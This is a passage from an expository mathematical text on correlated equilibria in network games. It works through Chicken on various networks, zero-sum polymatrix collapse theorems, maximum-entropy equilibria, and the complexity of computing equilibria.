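A player who receives Go knows that both neighbours will yield, so going pays 10 and yielding pays 8. A player who receives Yield thinks both neighbours are equally likely to go or to yield. Yielding then pays (2 + 8)/2 = 5 on average, and going pays (0 + 10)/2 = 5, so the player has no reason to disobey. Each player's expected payoff is 20/3, or about 6.67.

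As in two-player Chicken, the recommendations have to stay private. If the device announced "nobody goes", which is the state that raises the average, every player would expect 10 from going and 8 from yielding. Some of them would then go in any equilibrium, and the total in that state would be at most 24 instead of 32. Announcing either of the other two states would do no harm, because players who know that both neighbours are going prefer to yield.

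Players 1 and 3 learn nothing by comparing recommendations, because opposite players always receive the same one. If players 1 and 2 compared and both had Yield, they would know that nobody was going. Even without that certainty, a player who receives Yield will go if they think "nobody goes" is even slightly more likely than not. The remedy from the two-player game, making that outcome less likely, also works here. If its probability falls to 0.30, each player still averages 6.6.

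### Chicken on a triangle

Three players who are all linked to one another cannot be split into two groups with every link running between the groups. A public lottery can still coordinate them without private signals by picking one player to go while the other two yield. The player who goes gets 5 from each neighbour, for a total of 10. Each player who yields gets 1 from the player who goes and 4 from the other who yields, for a total of 5. The average payoff is 20/3 per player, the same as on the ring.

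Whichever player goes, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, even though the other two both yield and know it. If those two were playing only each other, either would rather go. On the triangle, going would gain 1 against the neighbour who yields but lose 1 against the neighbour who goes, so yielding is just as good. The third player's known action removes the gain from going, which the private device does by keeping a yielding player unsure whether a neighbour will go.

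Modica's notes include an example due to Moulin and Vial that has the same feature. Two players each choose from three actions that beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. The winner gets 4 and the loser gets 2, but a match gives both players 0. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players randomise evenly and expect 2. A device that picks evenly among the six profiles without a match gives each player an expected 3, and neither gains by disobeying. The recommendations have to stay private, because a player who knew they were about to lose would switch to the action that wins. If three players play the game on a triangle, a device can give each of them a different action. Each player then beats one neighbour and loses to the other, for a total of 6. Switching would create a match and give them at most 4, so the device can announce the whole assignment publicly and no player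 has a reason to deviate.

### A limit for every network

On the ring and on the triangle, each player has two neighbours and gets 20/3 on average, or 10/3 per link. No network can give a higher average, and the proof needs only the obedience conditions for Yield.

Obeying Yield gains a player 1 for each neighbour who goes and costs 1 for each neighbour who yields, so player i's obedience condition requires that

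Σ P(i yields, j goes) ≥ Σ P(i and j both yield),

where both sums run over i's neighbours j. Now add this inequality up over all the players. Each link appears twice, once from each end. On the left, a link contributes the probability that exactly one of its two players goes. On the right, it contributes twice the probability that both yield.

Let Y, M and Z be the probabilities that both players on a link yield, that exactly one goes, and that both go, each averaged over all the links in the network. The sum of the obedience conditions says that M ≥ 2Y. Since Y + M + Z = 1, it follows that 3Y ≤ 1, so Y is at most 1/3. The two players on a link get 8, 6 or 0 between them in these three cases, so their average total is

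8Y + 6M = 6 + 2Y − 6Z ≤ 6 + 2/3 = 20/3.

Dividing by two gives an average of at most 10/3 per player per link. Some players can get more than the average, such as the player chosen in the triangle lottery, who gets 5 per link.

One simple device reaches this limit on many networks. It sorts the players into three groups so that no link joins two players in the same group. It then picks one group at random, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells its members to go and everyone else to yield, so two neighbours never both go. When a player is told to yield, each neighbour is equally likely to have been told to go or to yield, so obeying is as good as going. On the triangle, each group is a single player. On the ring of four, players 1 and 3 form one group, players 2 and 4 form another, and the third group is empty, which is why the device sometimes tells nobody to go. The device also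 works on any line, tree or ring of any size.

### Four players who are all linked

If four players are all linked to one another, three groups are not enough, because two players would have to share a group. No device can reach the limit. A device would reach it only if two neighbours never both went and every player's obedience condition for Yield held with equality.

Let gᵢ be the probability that player i goes, and G the sum of these probabilities over all four players. As no two players ever go together, the probability that i yields while j goes is gⱼ, and the probability that both yield is 1 − gᵢ − gⱼ. Summing over i's three neighbours, equality requires

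G − gᵢ = 3 − 3gᵢ − (G − gᵢ), or gᵢ = 3 − 2G.

The right-hand side is the same for every player, so all four go with the same probability g. Then G = 4g, which gives g = 3 − 8g, and so g = 1/3. But if no two players ever go at once, the probability that somebody goes would be 4/3, which is impossible.

To find out how well these four players can do, count how many of them go:

| Players who go | Total payoff | Joint gain of the yielders from yielding | Total payoff + 2 × gain |
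|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | −12 | 24 |
| 1 | 42 | −3 | 36 |
| 2 | 32 | 2 | 36 |
| 3 | 18 | 3 | 24 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column compares what the players who yield get with what each would get by going instead. For example, if one player goes, each of the other three gets 9 from yielding and would get 10 from going. In a correlated equilibrium, the obedience conditions for Yield require the average of this column to be at least zero, so the average total payoff is no higher than the average of the last column. That average cannot exceed 36, which is 9 per player, or 3 from each of a player's links.

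A device can achieve an average payoff of 9 by telling one random player to go with probability 0.4 and two random players with probability 0.6. A player who receives Yield then considers it equally likely that one or two neighbours will go. The expected payoff is (9 + 6)/2 = 7.5 from yielding and (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5 from going, so the player gains nothing by disobeying the signal.

Public signals reach only about 8.44. The Nash equilibrium with the highest total has one player who always goes and three who each go with probability 1/4, and a lottery can decide who takes the favoured role. The average payoffs per player on the networks so far are as follows:

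| Network | Best with public signals | Best with private signals | Everyone yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players | 3 | 3.33 | 4 |
| Ring of four | 6 | 6.67 | 8 |
| Triangle | 6.67 | 6.67 | 8 |
| Four players, all linked | 8.44 | 9 | 12 |

Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2012), in *On the Value of Correlation*, propose two ratios for comparisons like this. The mediation value is the best total payoff in a correlated equilibrium divided by the best total in a Nash equilibrium. The enforcement value is the best total from any action profile divided by the best total in a correlated equilibrium, so it measures the loss from having a device that can recommend actions but not enforce them. In their example, the same two-player Chicken game, the ratios are 10/9 and 6/5, as they are on the ring of four. On the triangle, the mediation value is 1 because private signals add nothing to a public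 lottery. With four players all linked, the mediation value is 16/15 and the enforcement value rises to 4/3.

These gains are modest, but Ashlagi and colleagues show that gains in other games can be much larger. The mediation value of a game with two players and two actions each is at most 4/3. Chicken approaches this limit as x grows if going alone pays x instead of 5 and both yielding pays x − 1 each instead of 4. With three players, or with three actions for one of two players, there is no limit. The mediation value only makes sense for games without negative payoffs, and it changes when a constant is added to every payoff, even though incentives stay the same. Adding 10 to every payoff in Chicken lowers it from about 1.11 to 1.03.

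Ashlagi and colleagues also study games in which each player picks one of several facilities and is paid according to how many others pick the same one. Any player can affect any other, as on a network where all players are linked. Suppose a facility's payoff never rises as more players choose it. With two players, correlation cannot raise the total payoff, but with three players and two facilities, the mediation value can be arbitrarily large. If payoffs also fall linearly with the number of players, which makes the game polymatrix, the mediation value for two facilities is at most (√5 + 1)/2, about 1.62, for any number of players.

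### When correlation cannot change payoffs

In some games, a device cannot improve on the Nash equilibrium. Modica shows that in a correlated equilibrium, the device never recommends an action that is strictly worse than some other action whatever the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray with or without a device. The same is true on a network in which every link has a Prisoner's Dilemma. Forges and Ray mention a less obvious case from economics. Liu proved in 1996 that the Nash equilibrium is the only correlated equilibrium in a market where competing firms choose their output, demand is linear and each firm has a constant cost per unit.

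As Forges and Ray note, Aumann made clear in 1974 that correlation cannot improve on Nash equilibrium for both players in a two-player zero-sum game, since whatever one gains the other loses. This argument doesn't extend to games with three or more players, because two players could use a shared signal to gain at the expense of a third.

Cai, Candogan and colleagues (2016), in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, prove that this cannot happen if the players interact only in pairs. A polymatrix game is zero-sum if all the players' payoffs add up to zero for every action profile. In the simplest examples, the payoffs on each link add up to zero, but in others only the total over the whole network does. Cai and colleagues describe evaders who each choose an exit and inspectors who each watch one of the exits in their charge. An inspector gets 1 for each evader caught at the watched exit, and an evader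 who gets away gets 1. The payoffs always add up to the number of evaders, although the sum on each link isn't constant. Subtracting that number from one player's payoff makes the game zero-sum. Cai and colleagues also prove that any zero-sum polymatrix game can be rewritten so that the two payoffs on each link have a constant sum, without changing any player's total payoff in any profile.

"Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games: A Generalization of Minmax" proves that the marginals of any coarse correlated equilibrium of a zero-sum polymatrix game form a Nash equilibrium. If each player keeps the same frequencies of play but randomises independently, nobody can gain by deviating. The paper's proof uses a linear program, but the result can also be proved by comparing payoffs directly.

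Let wᵢ be player i's expected payoff when everyone follows the device, and let xᵢ be the marginal distribution of i's action, which is a mixed strategy. Write uᵢ(x) for i's expected payoff when all players independently use these mixed strategies, and uᵢ(r, x) for i's expected payoff from a fixed action r while the others independently use theirs.

Suppose player i opts out and plays r while the others follow the device. The payoff is a sum over i's links, and on each link it depends on the action of just one neighbour. To work out the average, it is enough to know how often each neighbour takes each action. It makes no difference whether the neighbours' actions are correlated with one another, so opting out pays exactly uᵢ(r, x). Since the device is a coarse correlated equilibrium,

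wᵢ ≥ uᵢ(r, x) for every action r.

Averaging the inequality wᵢ ≥ uᵢ(r, x) over r, with the probabilities in xᵢ, gives wᵢ ≥ uᵢ(x), so no player does worse with the device than with independent play. No player does better either, because payoffs sum to zero in both cases and someone else would have to do worse. Therefore wᵢ = uᵢ(x) for every player. Substituting this into the first inequality gives uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(r, x), so x is a Nash equilibrium with the same expected payoffs as the device.

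Both assumptions are necessary. Chicken is polymatrix but not zero-sum. In the device that gives 10/3, each driver goes with probability 1/3. If the drivers chose independently with these probabilities, each would prefer to go, because the other would yield with probability 2/3.

Two runners and a guard each choose one of two gates in a game that is zero-sum but not polymatrix. If the runners choose the same gate and the guard chooses the other, the runners escape and the guard pays each of them 1. Otherwise each runner pays the guard 1. If all three choose by tossing separate fair coins, the runners escape one time in four and each expects −1/2. If the runners share a fair coin that the guard cannot see, they escape half the time and each expects 0. This is a correlated equilibrium with the same marginals but better payoffs for the runners. The game is not polymatrix because each runner's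 payoff depends on the combination of the other runner's gate and the guard's, which no sum of separate two-player games can reproduce.

### A hidden coin on a star

Matching pennies on a star network, where one central player is linked to every other player, shows what the theorem does not settle. Suppose there are two outer players, and each wins 1 from the centre if their coin matches the centre's and loses 1 if it differs. The centre shows the same side to both. In one Nash equilibrium all three toss fair coins, and each has an expected payoff of 0.

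Now suppose the outer players all follow one hidden fair coin, while the centre still tosses its own. An outer player who receives heads learns nothing about the centre's toss, so its expected payoff is still 0 whichever side it shows. The centre also still expects 0 from either side against each outer player. This is therefore a correlated equilibrium, and the outer players' actions match perfectly although they have no link to each other.

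The runners gained from the same kind of coin because they had to act together to escape. On the star, each outer player is in a separate contest with the centre, and it does not help to know what happens in the other. The hidden coin only changes the spread of the centre's results:

| Centre's result | Independent coins | Shared hidden coin |
|---|---|---|
| Wins 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Breaks even | 1/2 | 0 |
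| Loses 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

If the payoffs were money and the centre disliked risk, the shared coin would make it worse off. The theorem would not apply in that case, because the centre's payoff would no longer be the sum of its payoffs on the two links. The coin also has to be kept secret from the centre, because a centre who saw it would show the opposite side and win 2 every time.

The coarse correlated equilibria "collapse" to Nash equilibria only in their marginals and expected payoffs. The correlation between players' actions can still differ a great deal, even between neighbours. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, three players on a triangle play matching pennies on each link, each trying to match the next player round and to differ from the one before. If all three show heads, each wins 1 and loses 1, for a total of 0, and would also get 0 by switching, so this is an equilibrium.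 All showing tails is one too. A public coin that chooses between the two makes all three players match every time, with the same marginals and expected payoffs as three independent fair coins.

The theorem allows a player's payoff to differ between equilibria, which cannot happen in two-player zero-sum games. Cai and colleagues give an example with three players in a line. The first must show heads. The second wants to differ from the first and match the third, while the third wants to differ from the second. If the second shows tails and the third shows heads, the payoffs along the line are −1, 0 and 1. If the second tosses a fair coin instead, all three expect 0. Both cases are equilibria. A signal can therefore change payoffs by selecting one Nash equilibrium over another, but it cannot produce payoffs that no Nash equilibrium gives.

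### Approximate equilibria and games that change over time

Suppose a device almost satisfies the conditions, so that no player can gain more than ε by opting out. With n players, the marginals then form an nε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than nε by deviating. The proof is nearly the same. The best fixed action against the marginals pays player i at most wᵢ + ε. The wᵢ sum to zero, so these best payoffs sum to at most nε. The payoffs uᵢ(x) also sum to zero, so the players' possible gains from deviating sum to at most nε. None of these gains is negative, so none can exceed nε. For two players, this is the 2ε bound in *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* (MacQueen, 2023). The guarantee is weaker on a large network, because the proof doesn't rule out a single player having the entire gain of nε. With 100 players and ε = 0.01, a player could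 gain as much as 1 by deviating, which is the entire stake in a game of matching pennies.

In a Markov game, the players meet repeatedly, and a state that can change from round to round determines the current payoffs. The players' actions can influence the next state. A device now recommends an action profile in each state, and a player can opt out by replacing their whole plan. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (Kalogiannis and Panageas, 2023) extends the collapse to these games, with the same bound of nε, under two conditions. The payoffs in every state must form a zero-sum polymatrix game, though the network can differ between states. In each state, a single player must control which state comes next, though that player can also differ between states.

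The condition on control has the same purpose as the polymatrix condition. If only one player's action affects the next state, the transition probabilities depend only on that player's marginal distribution, but if two players' actions combine to determine it, the probabilities also depend on how those actions are correlated.

Kalogiannis and Panageas show this with a three-player example. In each of two states, players 1 and 2 can take 1/20 or pass. If both take in the opening state, the game moves to a third state, where each loses 1/2. Otherwise it moves to the second state, where they can take or pass again. Player 3 has no choices and covers the others' gains and losses, so the payoffs always sum to zero. If a device uses a fair coin to choose exactly one of them to take each time, each expects 1/20 over two rounds, and neither gains by opting out. If they toss separate fair coins instead,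 the marginals are the same, but both take a quarter of the time in the opening state. Each then expects −13/160 and would do better by always passing, which gives 0. In effect, the rule for changing states creates a game of Chicken in which the loss from a crash comes one round later.

In *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions*, Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2023) instead require that a player's current payoff plus the value of future play can always be split into a sum over neighbours. With more than two players, this is possible exactly when the payoffs in each state can be split in this way and chance picks at most one controller in each round, whose action alone affects the next state. The players' actions cannot influence who the controller is. Every possible controller must also be linked to all the other players, because the next state matters to everyone.

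One example is a fashion game in which conformists want to match their neighbours and rebels want to differ from them. A randomly chosen influencer shifts the trend in each round. If every link joins a conformist to a rebel, the total payoff is constant, and subtracting that constant makes the game zero-sum.

For games without a final round, Park and colleagues prove that the marginals form a Nash equilibrium to within (n + 1)ε/(1 − γ), provided the device bases its recommendations on the current state and not on the history of play. Here n is the number of players, and γ is the discount factor, the weight of a payoff in the next round relative to one now. With three players, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.4.

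The collapse turns a coarse correlated equilibrium into a Nash equilibrium, but finding the coarse correlated equilibrium is a separate problem. It is easy in a one-shot polymatrix game. In a Markov game without a final round, Park and colleagues prove that finding even an approximate one is PPAD-hard if the device must use the same recommendations every time the game returns to a state and the network contains a triangle or a chain of three links. Stars are the only connected networks that contain neither.

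## How the network shapes the correlations between players

The hidden coin on the star made two players with no link between them act alike without changing anyone's expected payoff. Devices can also produce far more complex correlations. Any lottery over Nash equilibria is a correlated equilibrium, so a game with exponentially many Nash equilibria has correlated equilibria that would take an exponentially long list of probabilities to write down, even on a simple network. *Correlated Equilibria in Graphical Games* (Kakade, Kearns and colleagues, 2003) shows that every combination of expected payoffs a correlated equilibrium can give also comes from one whose dependences follow the network, so little of this complexity matters for what players earn.

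### What obedience depends on

A player's neighbourhood consists of the player and all their neighbours. In a graphical game, player i's gain from obeying depends only on the actions in i's neighbourhood. We can therefore group the action profiles that agree there and add up their probabilities. The obedience condition becomes

Σ Pᵢ(aᵢ, a_N) × [uᵢ(aᵢ, a_N) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a_N)] ≥ 0,

where a_N lists the neighbours' actions and Pᵢ is the marginal for i's neighbourhood. The sum has one term for each combination of the neighbours' actions. Player i's expected payoff depends on the same marginal.

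Kakade and colleagues compare distributions by their neighbourhood marginals. If two distributions have the same marginal for every neighbourhood, they give every player the same expected payoff in every game on that network, and if one is a correlated equilibrium, so is the other. Without knowing the payoffs, no looser test would guarantee equal expected payoffs. If the marginals differ in some neighbourhood, then some combination of actions there has a different probability under each distribution. In a game where a player gets 1 for that combination and 0 otherwise, the player's expected payoff differs between the two distributions.

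A device can give players the same expected payoffs as a correlated equilibrium without being one itself. In Chicken, the traffic light gives each driver an expected payoff of 3. A device that tells both drivers to yield with probability 3/4 and both to go with probability 1/4 also gives each driver 3 if both obey. But a driver told to yield by this second device knows the other is yielding too, and so does better by going.

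### The distribution with the greatest entropy

Many distributions can share the same neighbourhood marginals. Kakade and colleagues pick the one with the greatest entropy. The entropy of a distribution Q is Σ Q(a) × log(1/Q(a)), summed over all action profiles, and it measures how unpredictable the outcome is. If we fix only two players' individual marginals, the joint distribution with the greatest entropy makes the players' actions independent. More generally, maximising entropy adds no dependence beyond what the fixed marginals imply.

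The proof starts from any correlated equilibrium P and considers every distribution with the same neighbourhood marginals. There is at least one, namely P itself. Entropy is strictly concave, so exactly one of these distributions, Q, has the greatest entropy. Q is a correlated equilibrium with the same payoffs as P, because it has the same neighbourhood marginals. To find its form, Kakade and colleagues attach a Lagrange multiplier to each fixed probability, that is, to each combination of actions in each neighbourhood. At the maximum, log Q(a) is a constant plus one multiplier per player, which gives

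Q(a) = (1/Z) × ψ₁ × ψ₂ × … × ψₙ.

Each factor ψᵢ depends only on the actions in player i's neighbourhood, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Statisticians call a distribution of this form a Markov network. Describing one on a ring of 100 players with two actions each takes 800 numbers, the same as the number of payoffs.

For every correlated equilibrium of a graphical game, there is another that gives each player the same expected payoff as the first and is a Markov network on the game's graph.

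The form of Q also shows which players' actions are independent once we know what others do. We draw a line between every two players who belong to a common neighbourhood. If a group of players blocks every route between i and j in this enlarged graph, anyone who knows the group's actions learns nothing about j's action from seeing i's. Kakade and colleagues call the dependences this rule allows "essential" and the others "spurious".

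The theorem preserves expected payoffs, but not how much payoffs vary or what players could learn by comparing their recommendations. It also offers no simplification for the centre of a star, whose neighbourhood is the whole network.

The product form can also fail when a device never picks certain profiles. An example on the ring of four is a device that gives positive probability to every profile except "nobody goes" and "everyone goes except player 4". No other distribution has the same neighbourhood marginals, and no product of neighbourhood factors equals the device's distribution, because any factor that rules out "nobody goes" also rules out a profile in which only one player goes. Products of positive factors can still approximate the distribution arbitrarily closely. Ortiz, Schapire and Kakade attach a similar qualification to their formulas in *Maximum Entropy Correlated Equilibria*.

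### Chicken on a path of three

Suppose player B is linked to A and C, who are not linked to each other, and each linked pair plays Chicken. B's neighbourhood is the entire network, so the general theorem does not simplify the problem. But the game is polymatrix, meaning that each player's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from their links, so obedience depends only on the joint distribution of actions on each link, as Kamisetty, Xing and Langmead (2011) point out in *Approximating Correlated Equilibria using Relaxations on the Marginal Polytope*.

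On this path, reaching the limit of 20/3 per link fixes the link marginals completely, because linked players must then never both go and every obedience condition for Yield must hold with equality. If a, b and c are the probabilities that A, B and C go, the conditions are

- for A: b = 1 − a − b
- for C: b = 1 − b − c
- for B: a + c = (1 − a − b) + (1 − b − c).

The conditions for A and C give a = c = 1 − 2b, and B's condition then gives b = 1/3, so each player goes with probability 1/3. On each link, both players yield, only one goes, or only the other goes, each with probability 1/3, as in the best two-player device.

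The correlation coefficient measures dependence on a scale from −1 to 1. For two players who each go with probability 1/3, it is the probability that both go, minus 1/9, divided by 2/9. Linked players never both go, so their correlation is −1/2. A and C can be related in many ways, including these three:

| Who goes | Ends together | Separate coins | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
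| A and C | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Only A | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Only C | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Nobody | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| **Correlation of A and C** | 1 | 1/4 | −1/2 |

All three are correlated equilibria in which A and C expect 10/3 each and B expects 20/3. Mixtures of them are also equilibria, so the correlation between A's and C's actions can take any value from −1/2 to 1 without changing anyone's expected payoff.

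"Separate coins" has the greatest entropy of all distributions with these link marginals. When B yields, A and C act as if each tossed their own fair coin, so once we know B's action, A's action carries no information about C's. The distribution is a Markov network on the path, with one factor per link, and has the same form as the Ising model of magnetism.

The three devices differ in ways that expected payoffs do not show. When B yields under "ends together", B gets either 8 or 2, but under "one at a time" B always gets 5. If A and C compare recommendations under "separate coins" or "one at a time", and A has Yield while C has Go, A can work out that B is yielding, and will go. Under "ends together" the two recommendations are always the same, so A and C learn nothing by comparing them.

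If B's payoff is not a sum over links, the correlation between A's and C's actions can determine whether B obeys. Suppose B earns a bonus of 1 for going when both A and C go. After receiving Yield, B still expects 5 from obeying. Going now gives an expected payoff of 5.5 under "ends together", 5.25 under "separate coins" and 5 under "one at a time", so only "one at a time" remains an equilibrium.

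### How correlation fades along a longer path

The Markov network extends to a path of any length. The player at one end goes with probability 1/3. Along the path, each player yields if the previous one goes, and otherwise goes with probability 1/2. If a player goes with probability x, the next goes with probability (1 − x)/2, or 1/3 − (x − 1/3)/2. At each link, the gap between the probability and its unconditional value of 1/3 halves and changes sign. The correlation between two players k links apart is therefore (−1/2)ᵏ.

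| Links apart | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correlation** | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.001 |
| **Chance that one goes if the other does** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.334 |

The same expected payoffs are possible without this decay. The three-group device from the ring of four also works here, with the odd-numbered players as one group, the even-numbered players as another and the third group empty. It has the same link marginals and expected payoffs as the Markov network. But players an even number of links apart always take the same action, however long the path is, and players an odd number of links apart have a correlation of −1/2.

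In a coordination game, the link marginals can force dependence across the whole network. If all players follow one public coin, neighbours always match, so the correlation on each link is 1, and any distribution with these link marginals makes every player on a path match. On a path where every player has two actions, the Markov network's correlation between two players is the product of the correlations on the links between them. If neighbours match only 95% of the time, with A and B equally likely, each link has a correlation of 0.9, and the Markov network's correlation falls to 0.35 after ten links and 0.005 after fifty.

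*Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs* (2026) proves that correlations decay exponentially with distance in a different setting. Its players act over time, each subject to an independent source of randomness, and the result concerns the game's unique Nash equilibrium. With no correlation device, dependence can spread only as neighbours respond to one another. Correlations produced by a device need not fade with distance, because the device can link any two players directly.

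### The most random equilibrium of all

Kakade and colleagues maximise entropy among distributions with given marginals, while Ortiz and colleagues maximise it over all the correlated equilibria of a game. They suggest the resulting equilibrium for players who agree on a joint plan but want their own actions to be hard to predict from everyone else's. In this equilibrium, if a player changes only how their action depends on the others' actions, and the result is still a correlated equilibrium, their action will be no harder to predict.

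The solution gives each profile a probability proportional to

exp(−Σ λ × gain from disobeying),

where the sum covers every player and every alternative to that player's action in the profile. Each obedience condition has its own multiplier λ ≥ 0, which is zero if the condition holds with a margin. A player with two actions needs only two multipliers, however many neighbours they have.

The most random correlated equilibrium, the one with the greatest entropy, can give players low payoffs. In Chicken on any network, choosing actions by independent fair coin flips is a Nash equilibrium, and it has the greatest possible entropy because it makes every profile equally likely. The most random correlated equilibrium therefore has no correlation, and each pair of linked players expects a total payoff of 5 from their link instead of 20/3. Ortiz and colleagues expect that in other games, some correlated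 equilibria have higher total payoffs than the most random one and some have lower.

The 2025 paper *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* also combines equilibrium with a graph's conditional independences, but it makes them part of the definition of equilibrium and starts from "dependency equilibrium" instead of Aumann's correlated equilibrium.

### Finding an equilibrium on a tree

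Neighbourhood marginals also give a way to compute equilibria. In place of the linear program with one variable per action profile, Kakade and colleagues use one with a variable for each combination of actions in each neighbourhood. It has three kinds of constraint:

- every obedience condition, written with neighbourhood marginals
- probabilities that are non-negative and sum to one in each neighbourhood
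- agreement between neighbourhoods, so that two neighbourhoods with players in common give the same probabilities for those players' actions.

Every correlated equilibrium satisfies these constraints. A solution to the program is a set of marginals, however, and some sets of marginals do not fit together into any joint distribution. On a tree they always do. The joint distribution is

Q(a) = product of the neighbourhood marginals ÷ product of the link marginals,

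with one marginal in the numerator for each player and one in the denominator for each link. The division is needed because the two neighbourhoods at the ends of a link both count that link. Any linear objective can be maximised over these marginals, so the program finds the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, or the one that is best for a particular player.

For a polymatrix game, link marginals are enough. The numerator then has one marginal per link, and the denominator has each player's own marginal raised to the number of their neighbours minus one. For Chicken on the path A, B, C, the probability that A and C go while B yields is (1/3 × 1/3) ÷ 2/3 = 1/6, as in the "separate coins" column. With 100 players on a path, the program has 99 links × 4 action pairs = 396 variables.

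Papadimitriou and Roughgarden give a more direct proof for trees that also shows how to run the device. The device starts at any player and draws actions for that player and their neighbours from the neighbourhood marginal. It then moves outwards, drawing each new player's action from the next marginal, given the actions already drawn. The agreement constraints ensure that the next marginal never assigns probability zero to those earlier actions.

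### Networks with loops

On a network with loops, the marginals for linked players can be consistent wherever they overlap even though no joint distribution produces them all. Suppose each link of a triangle has the marginals of the traffic light, so that exactly one of its two players goes, each with probability 1/2. These marginals are consistent because each player goes with probability 1/2 on both of their links, but no joint distribution produces them because three players with only two actions cannot all choose different ones.

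This affects payoffs when four fully linked players play Chicken. Marginals of 1/3 on every link satisfy all the constraints of the small program, so its maximum is 10 per player, but the best correlated equilibrium gives each player only 9. The program's maximum is still an upper bound, because every correlated equilibrium satisfies the program's constraints.

Kamisetty and colleagues tighten the bound with cycle inequalities. Any loop must contain an even number of links between players who choose different actions, which limits how often linked players can differ on average. They tested the method on random games with 16 players and two actions, small enough to solve exactly. With link marginals and cycle inequalities, the bound on the total was always within 1% of the true value. Random payoffs may be an easy test, though. Four-player Chicken has a gap of 11%, and cycle inequalities do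 not reduce it because the marginals of 1/3 satisfy them for every loop.

An upper bound can be enough to answer a practical question. Kamisetty and colleagues modelled a drug and its target protein as a game with 21 players and 38 links, in which the protein's players choose mutations. The exact calculation needed more memory than a desktop computer had, but the bound showed that the binding energy was at most −5.83 kcal/mol in any correlated equilibrium. Negative energy means that the drug binds, so in this model no equilibrium pattern of mutations stops the drug from binding.

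An exact answer is possible if the loops are limited. One can group the players into overlapping clusters that form a tree, and use a marginal distribution for each cluster. For Chicken on a ring of 100, clusters that contain player 1 and two consecutive players are enough, which takes 98 × 8 = 784 variables. The tree-width of a network is one less than the smallest possible size of the largest cluster in such a grouping. It is 1 for a tree, 2 for a ring, and n for an n × n grid. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden prove that the best correlated equilibrium of a graphical game can be found in polynomial time if the tree-width is bounded. On a large grid, the number of variables and the running time grow exponentially with the grid's width.

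### Some equilibrium in any compact game

Finding a single correlated equilibrium is computationally easy on any network. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden proved this with their "ellipsoid against hope" method, which turns Hart and Schmeidler's existence proof into an algorithm.

Each obedience condition can be assigned a weight of zero or more. Each action profile then has a weighted sum of what the players would gain by obeying each condition. If some weights made this sum −1 or less in every profile, the game would have no correlated equilibrium, because the average of the sum over a correlated equilibrium can't be negative. Hart and Schmeidler rule out such weights by showing that, for any weights, the players can randomise independently so that the sum averages exactly zero.

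Papadimitriou and Roughgarden use the ellipsoid method to search for a solution to the dual linear program, even though none exists. The method encloses the possible solutions in a stretched ball, tests the centre, cuts away a half that cannot contain a solution, and encloses the rest in a smaller ball. Each failed test produces a set of independent strategies, one for each player. After polynomially many steps the ball is too small to contain a solution, and the collected sets are enough to prove that none exists. By linear duality, some weighted average of these sets satisfies every obedience condition, and a small linear program finds the weights. A device can then draw one set according to the weights and draw each player's action from it independently. It must keep the choice of set secret, because a single set is generally not a Nash equilibrium.

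The only step that depends on the kind of game is calculating expected payoffs when players act independently. In a graphical game this means going through the combinations of actions in one neighbourhood, and in a polymatrix game it means adding up the expected payoffs from each link. The method therefore works for both on any network, and also for congestion games, where payoffs depend on how many players use the same resources.

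The original method can fail to find an exact equilibrium. Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2010) showed this with a symmetric game with three players and two actions, where the only correlated equilibrium of the kind the method looks for has irrational probabilities. With a small change, the method could still find approximate equilibria quickly. Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2010), in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, removed the problem by replacing each set of independent strategies with a single action profile. They fix an action for each player in turn, keeping the expected value of the weighted sum at zero or above. Such an action always exists because an average can't be higher than all the numbers in it.

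Their result is an exact equilibrium that has rational probabilities and uses few action profiles. The number of profiles is at most one plus the sum of d(d − 1) over all players, where d is the player's number of actions. With 100 players and two actions each, the device chooses among at most 201 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible profiles.

### Why the best equilibrium is harder to find

To find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff, the same approach must find, for given weights, a profile whose total payoff plus the weighted sum exceeds some target. Independent strategies that make the weighted sum average zero no longer help, because their total payoff may be low. Even if all the weights are zero, deciding whether any profile has a total payoff above the target is NP-hard for many compact games.

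Papadimitriou and Roughgarden prove that finding a correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard in graphical games, even if each player has a limited number of neighbours. They credit the same result for polymatrix games to Bernhard von Stengel. Their proof for graphical games starts from a logical formula made of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Each variable is a player who picks true or false and always earns 0. Each clause is a player who names one of its three variables and earns 1 if that variable's choice makes the clause true.

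An equilibrium of this game is easy to find. The variable players earn 0 whatever they choose, so any choice will do, and each clause player names a variable that satisfies the clause if there is one. But the clause players can all earn 1 at once only if a single assignment of true and false satisfies the whole formula. A fast method for finding the best correlated equilibrium could therefore be used to decide quickly whether such a formula has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem.

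*A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games* (Jiang and Leyton-Brown, 2011) shows that one can quickly find the best correlated equilibrium if one can quickly find the profile with the highest adjusted total. A profile's adjusted total is its total payoff plus a weighted sum of the players' gains from following their signals instead of deviating. For any nonnegative weights, the highest adjusted total is an upper bound on the total payoff of every correlated equilibrium, and with the right weights the bound is exact. The limit of 36 for four fully linked players in Chicken is a bound of this kind, with a weight of 2 on each player's gain from following a Yield signal.

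In a polymatrix game, the adjusted payoffs are still sums over links. On a tree, a method can work inwards from the ends, recording for each player and action the highest total adjusted payoff that the player's branch can reach. This takes polynomial time even if some players have many neighbours. On a star, for example, a program based on neighbourhood marginals would be exponentially large. Kamisetty and colleagues independently found a polynomial-time method for the same games.

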